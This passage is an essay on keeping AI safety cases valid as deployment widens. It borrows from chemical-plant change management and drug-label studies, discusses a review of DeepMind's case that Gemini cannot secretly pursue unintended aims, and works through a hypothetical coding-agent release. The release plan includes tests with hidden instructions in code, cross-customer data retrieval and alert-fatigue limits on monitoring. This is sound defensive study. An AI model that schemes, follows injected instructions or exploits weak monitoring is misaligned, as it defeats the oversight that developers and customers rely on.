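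The studies are still an imperfect guide to what people do after a release. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* describes a survey in which 54% of people buying a type of heartburn medicine did not meet the criteria on its label. Drug studies also have no counterpart to a hostile user who spends weeks working out how to turn the product against somebody else, so a developer needs skilled testers to cover that case.

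### Reviewing a change before making it

In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Nobody had properly checked the design. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. Accidents like this led chemical companies to adopt *management of change*, a procedure for reviewing modifications before making them.

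US plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to follow such a procedure since the 1990s. Before a change, the plant must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train the affected workers before it starts up again. A "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification, does not need a review.

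An exemption like this would suit an AI agent's tools because it depends on what a change does, not how small it looks. Asking how long a change will last would also be useful, because a company may give an agent extra permissions for one project and forget to remove them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to control changes in a similar way. They point out that safety evidence for one version of a model guarantees nothing about the next. Their example is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although the underlying product had passed earlier checks.

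The chemical rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but an AI company can keep the equivalents of all these the same and still give a million new people access to its system. A version of the rule for AI should therefore also require a review for new kinds of users, new sources of text, new permissions and large increases in use.

### Keeping a list of assumptions

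Management of change works only if somebody recognises the change. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method that also covers changes nobody planned. Engineers write down the assumptions behind their safety analysis and decide how they will find out if one stops being true. Leveson recommends concentrating on assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's life, since people are bad at estimating how likely a rare failure is.

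Suppose a company's agent can query the customer database, and the safety analysis assumes that only the company's engineers can influence its queries. Leveson's method would lead the company to prepare in several ways:

- It would try to keep the assumption true, for example by requiring a staff login.
- It would limit the damage if the assumption failed, for example by giving the agent an account that cannot read passwords.
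- It would name future events that require a new review, such as a proposal to connect the agent to email.
- It would check the assumption regularly, for example with a weekly list of everything the agent reads.

For Google's public keys, such a list might have included "these keys open only services that are safe to expose". The team adding Gemini could then have seen that its plan contradicted the assumption. The method would have been less useful for Shellshock, because nobody seems to have known there was an assumption to list. Asking outsiders to look for missing assumptions can reduce this weakness but not eliminate it.

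### What AI researchers propose

Barrett and colleagues spent three months reviewing a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. A model that 50 researchers use in isolation is much less dangerous than the same model with permission to change Android.

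They recommend that developers state which groups will have access, what tasks and tools the model will have, how much it may do without approval and who supervises it. A safety case should also have measurable *validity boundaries*, the limits beyond which its conclusion no longer applies. These would be tied to the model's version, its abilities and the setting in which people use it. A change in the scope of deployment would be one trigger for a new evaluation.

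A safety case can also become invalid without any new users. The DeepMind case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including an understanding of its own situation. Developers are trying to improve these abilities because they make models more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore want such a case to specify which observations would show that it no longer holds. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research, so their criticism does not show that the company released the model on weak grounds.

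The second proposal resembles Leveson's list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Such an estimate may assume that a certain attack requires an expert, or that a defence stops most attempts. The participants suggested recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the assessors are in it. When new information arrives, the assessors could see which parts of the estimate to revise.

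Participants did not agree on how often to update these estimates. They generally thought that important events, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. With a schedule alone, assessors may react too slowly when conditions change quickly and waste effort when little has changed. But somebody needs access to the relevant information and the authority to act on it, and participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

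Neither document tests whether its recommendations reduce harm, but both address the gap identified in the previous sections. Under either proposal, a change in who can reach a model, or in what attackers can do, could require a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

### A worked example: opening an internal coding assistant

The company in this example is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. Its 400 engineers use an AI agent that reads code and bug reports, edits files and runs tests. After a year without a serious incident, the company wants to sell the assistant to 50,000 outside programmers. Its safety judgement depends on at least five access assumptions:

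| Access assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that would test it | Result that would stop or narrow the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only employees give the agent instructions | A criminal buys an account or steals one | Skilled testers with customer accounts make 300 attempts to get help with an attack | Any success: sell only to vetted companies until repaired |
| Colleagues wrote everything the agent reads | Customers' projects contain strangers' code and bug reports | Testers hide instructions in both | Any leaked secret: release without internet access |
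| Every user may see everything the agent can open | One customer's request reaches another customer's code | Testers put a marked file in one account and try to get it from another | Any retrieval: stop the release |
| Users notice dangerous changes before accepting them | Beginners approve whatever the agent suggests | 300 new users review changes, including one that deletes data | More than 19 people accept the deletion: remove the agent's power to delete |
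| Staff can investigate every alarm | Alarms grow with the number of customers | Staff work through a simulated day of alarms that includes 20 real problems | More than one missed: admit fewer customers |

The year without incidents is weak evidence for the first two assumptions, because the company's engineers had no reason to attack it and the agent read mostly their own work. Testing these assumptions would still leave some risk. Even if all 300 attempts to get the agent's help with an attack fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. The company would also need to watch for misuse and be able to close accounts.

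The third assumption needs a stricter standard. Ordinary software can keep customers' files apart with an exact rule, so if the agent retrieves another customer's file even once, the rule is missing or broken. Testing a thousand more requests to calculate how often it happens would waste time. The company should repair the separation, then repeat the test both through the agent and with direct requests to its tools.

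For the fourth assumption, the company can copy the drug studies. It would recruit people who resemble its future customers, including beginners, and give them only the help pages they would have after the release. With 300 participants, the lower end of the confidence interval would reach 90% only if at most 19 accept the deletion. The company should also check the beginners separately, since experienced programmers could raise the average. Paris and Rismani note that accidents often happen when people have different ideas of how a system works, even if every component works correctly. For instance, a customer may believe the agent is editing a practice copy when it is editing the live website.

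The fifth assumption can be checked mostly with arithmetic. If each of the 400 engineers gives the agent ten tasks a day and 0.5% of tasks set off an alarm, staff have 20 alarms a day to investigate. With 50,000 customers who use the agent as much as the engineers do, they would have 2,500. If staff can properly investigate 200 alarms a day, the company can admit about 4,000 such customers. To admit more, it would have to hire more staff or reduce false alarms without missing real problems.

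The company should set these limits before it sees the results, when it is easier to be honest about what would be unacceptable. It should also keep the list after the release. If it later lets the agent read customers' email, it would have to repeat the second test but probably not the fourth.

### Is this practical?

A software company may add customers every hour and connect new tools every week, so reviewing every change would halt its work. It can instead review only the changes that affect an assumption on its list. Adding a hundred customers of the usual kind would not require a review unless it brought the total close to the limit of 4,000. The first sale to a school would require one, because pupils might be less likely to notice a dangerous change. Software can make some of these checks, for instance by comparing the agent's current permissions with the approved ones every night.

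This only partly answers the objection, because an employee may not realise that a change affects an assumption. A regular review of the whole list, like the quarterly reports that Delaney and colleagues propose, would catch some of what the individual checks miss.

Full reviews are also slow. One round took Barrett and colleagues about four months of full-time work, spread among six people over three months. Fable 5's public release came only nine weeks after Mythos Preview's restricted one. A developer can save time by writing the safety case while building the product and later rechecking only the parts that a change affects. Reviewers can also start with the basic questions. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer cooperation from DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before studying the rest.

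Some reviews will still delay a useful product, and delay can do harm. Thomas Pickering, a heart specialist who voted for lovastatin in 2007, argued that the drug was very safe and that many people who needed a statin were not getting one. A company that delays a tool for finding software flaws may leave its customers open to attack. A long review is easiest to justify when nobody could undo the harm from wider access, as with publishing a model's weights.

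The third objection is that people ignore constant alarms. If only five of the 2,500 daily alarms are real, staff will investigate 499 false alarms for every real one and will soon expect the next one to be false. Barrett and colleagues list this "alert fatigue" as one reason human supervision of AI may be weaker than developers assume. Similarly, each warning added to a drug label can draw attention away from the others.

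The company should have fewer alarms and decide in advance what action each one should trigger. If nobody can name an action for an alarm, the company should remove that alarm. For the most serious alarms, software can act before a person does, for example by cutting off the agent's internet access until somebody has investigated. This will sometimes interrupt an honest customer's work, so the company should reserve it for cases where waiting could do much more harm.

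### Thresholds, trials or safer designs?

A threshold such as the 90% target makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But the FDA treats its thresholds as targets, and it approved Opill even though half of the 14 comprehension results fell short. That flexibility was reasonable because the FDA does not sell the pill, and independent advisers discussed the evidence in public. A developer that sets its own threshold has a financial interest in releasing the product even if it misses, so it should either treat the threshold as binding or let an outsider decide on exceptions. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted this outsider to be an organisation that does not also sell services to the developer.

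A reversible trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to set a threshold for. The coding company could let 50 customers use the assistant for a month on copies of their projects, so that a deletion would do no lasting harm. The company would learn how people use the product but, as with Anthropic's partners, probably little about attackers. It should still fix known faults before the trial. If one customer can already read another's code, the trial would expose 50 customers to a risk the company could have removed.

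A safer design can make some assumptions unnecessary. If each customer's agent runs on a separate machine with its own credentials, the company depends much less on customers' honesty or on the agent resisting hidden instructions. Marzouk's "Secure for AI" principle has a similar aim. However, Redis's protected mode shows that a safe default can fail if operators can easily switch it off. Separate machines also cost more, and strict limits can prevent useful work.

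Research on statins suggests that redesigning how people make a decision can work better than explaining it to them. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) describes a study in which 1,196 people used a web application to find out whether they qualified for a nonprescription statin. The result was appropriate for more than 90% of them, compared with about 72% in the lovastatin study. The two studies differed in other ways, so the application may not explain the whole difference, and only 4.1% of the participants had limited literacy. But people using the application didn't have to combine several medical criteria in their heads, which many people using the lovastatin label had failed to do.

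The company should start with the coding assistant's design, because separating customers' files and limiting the agent's permissions would prevent the worst outcomes whoever the users are. It could then use thresholds to test what still depends on users, such as whether beginners notice a dangerous change. It should run a reversible trial last, when it can probably repair any remaining problems it didn't foresee.
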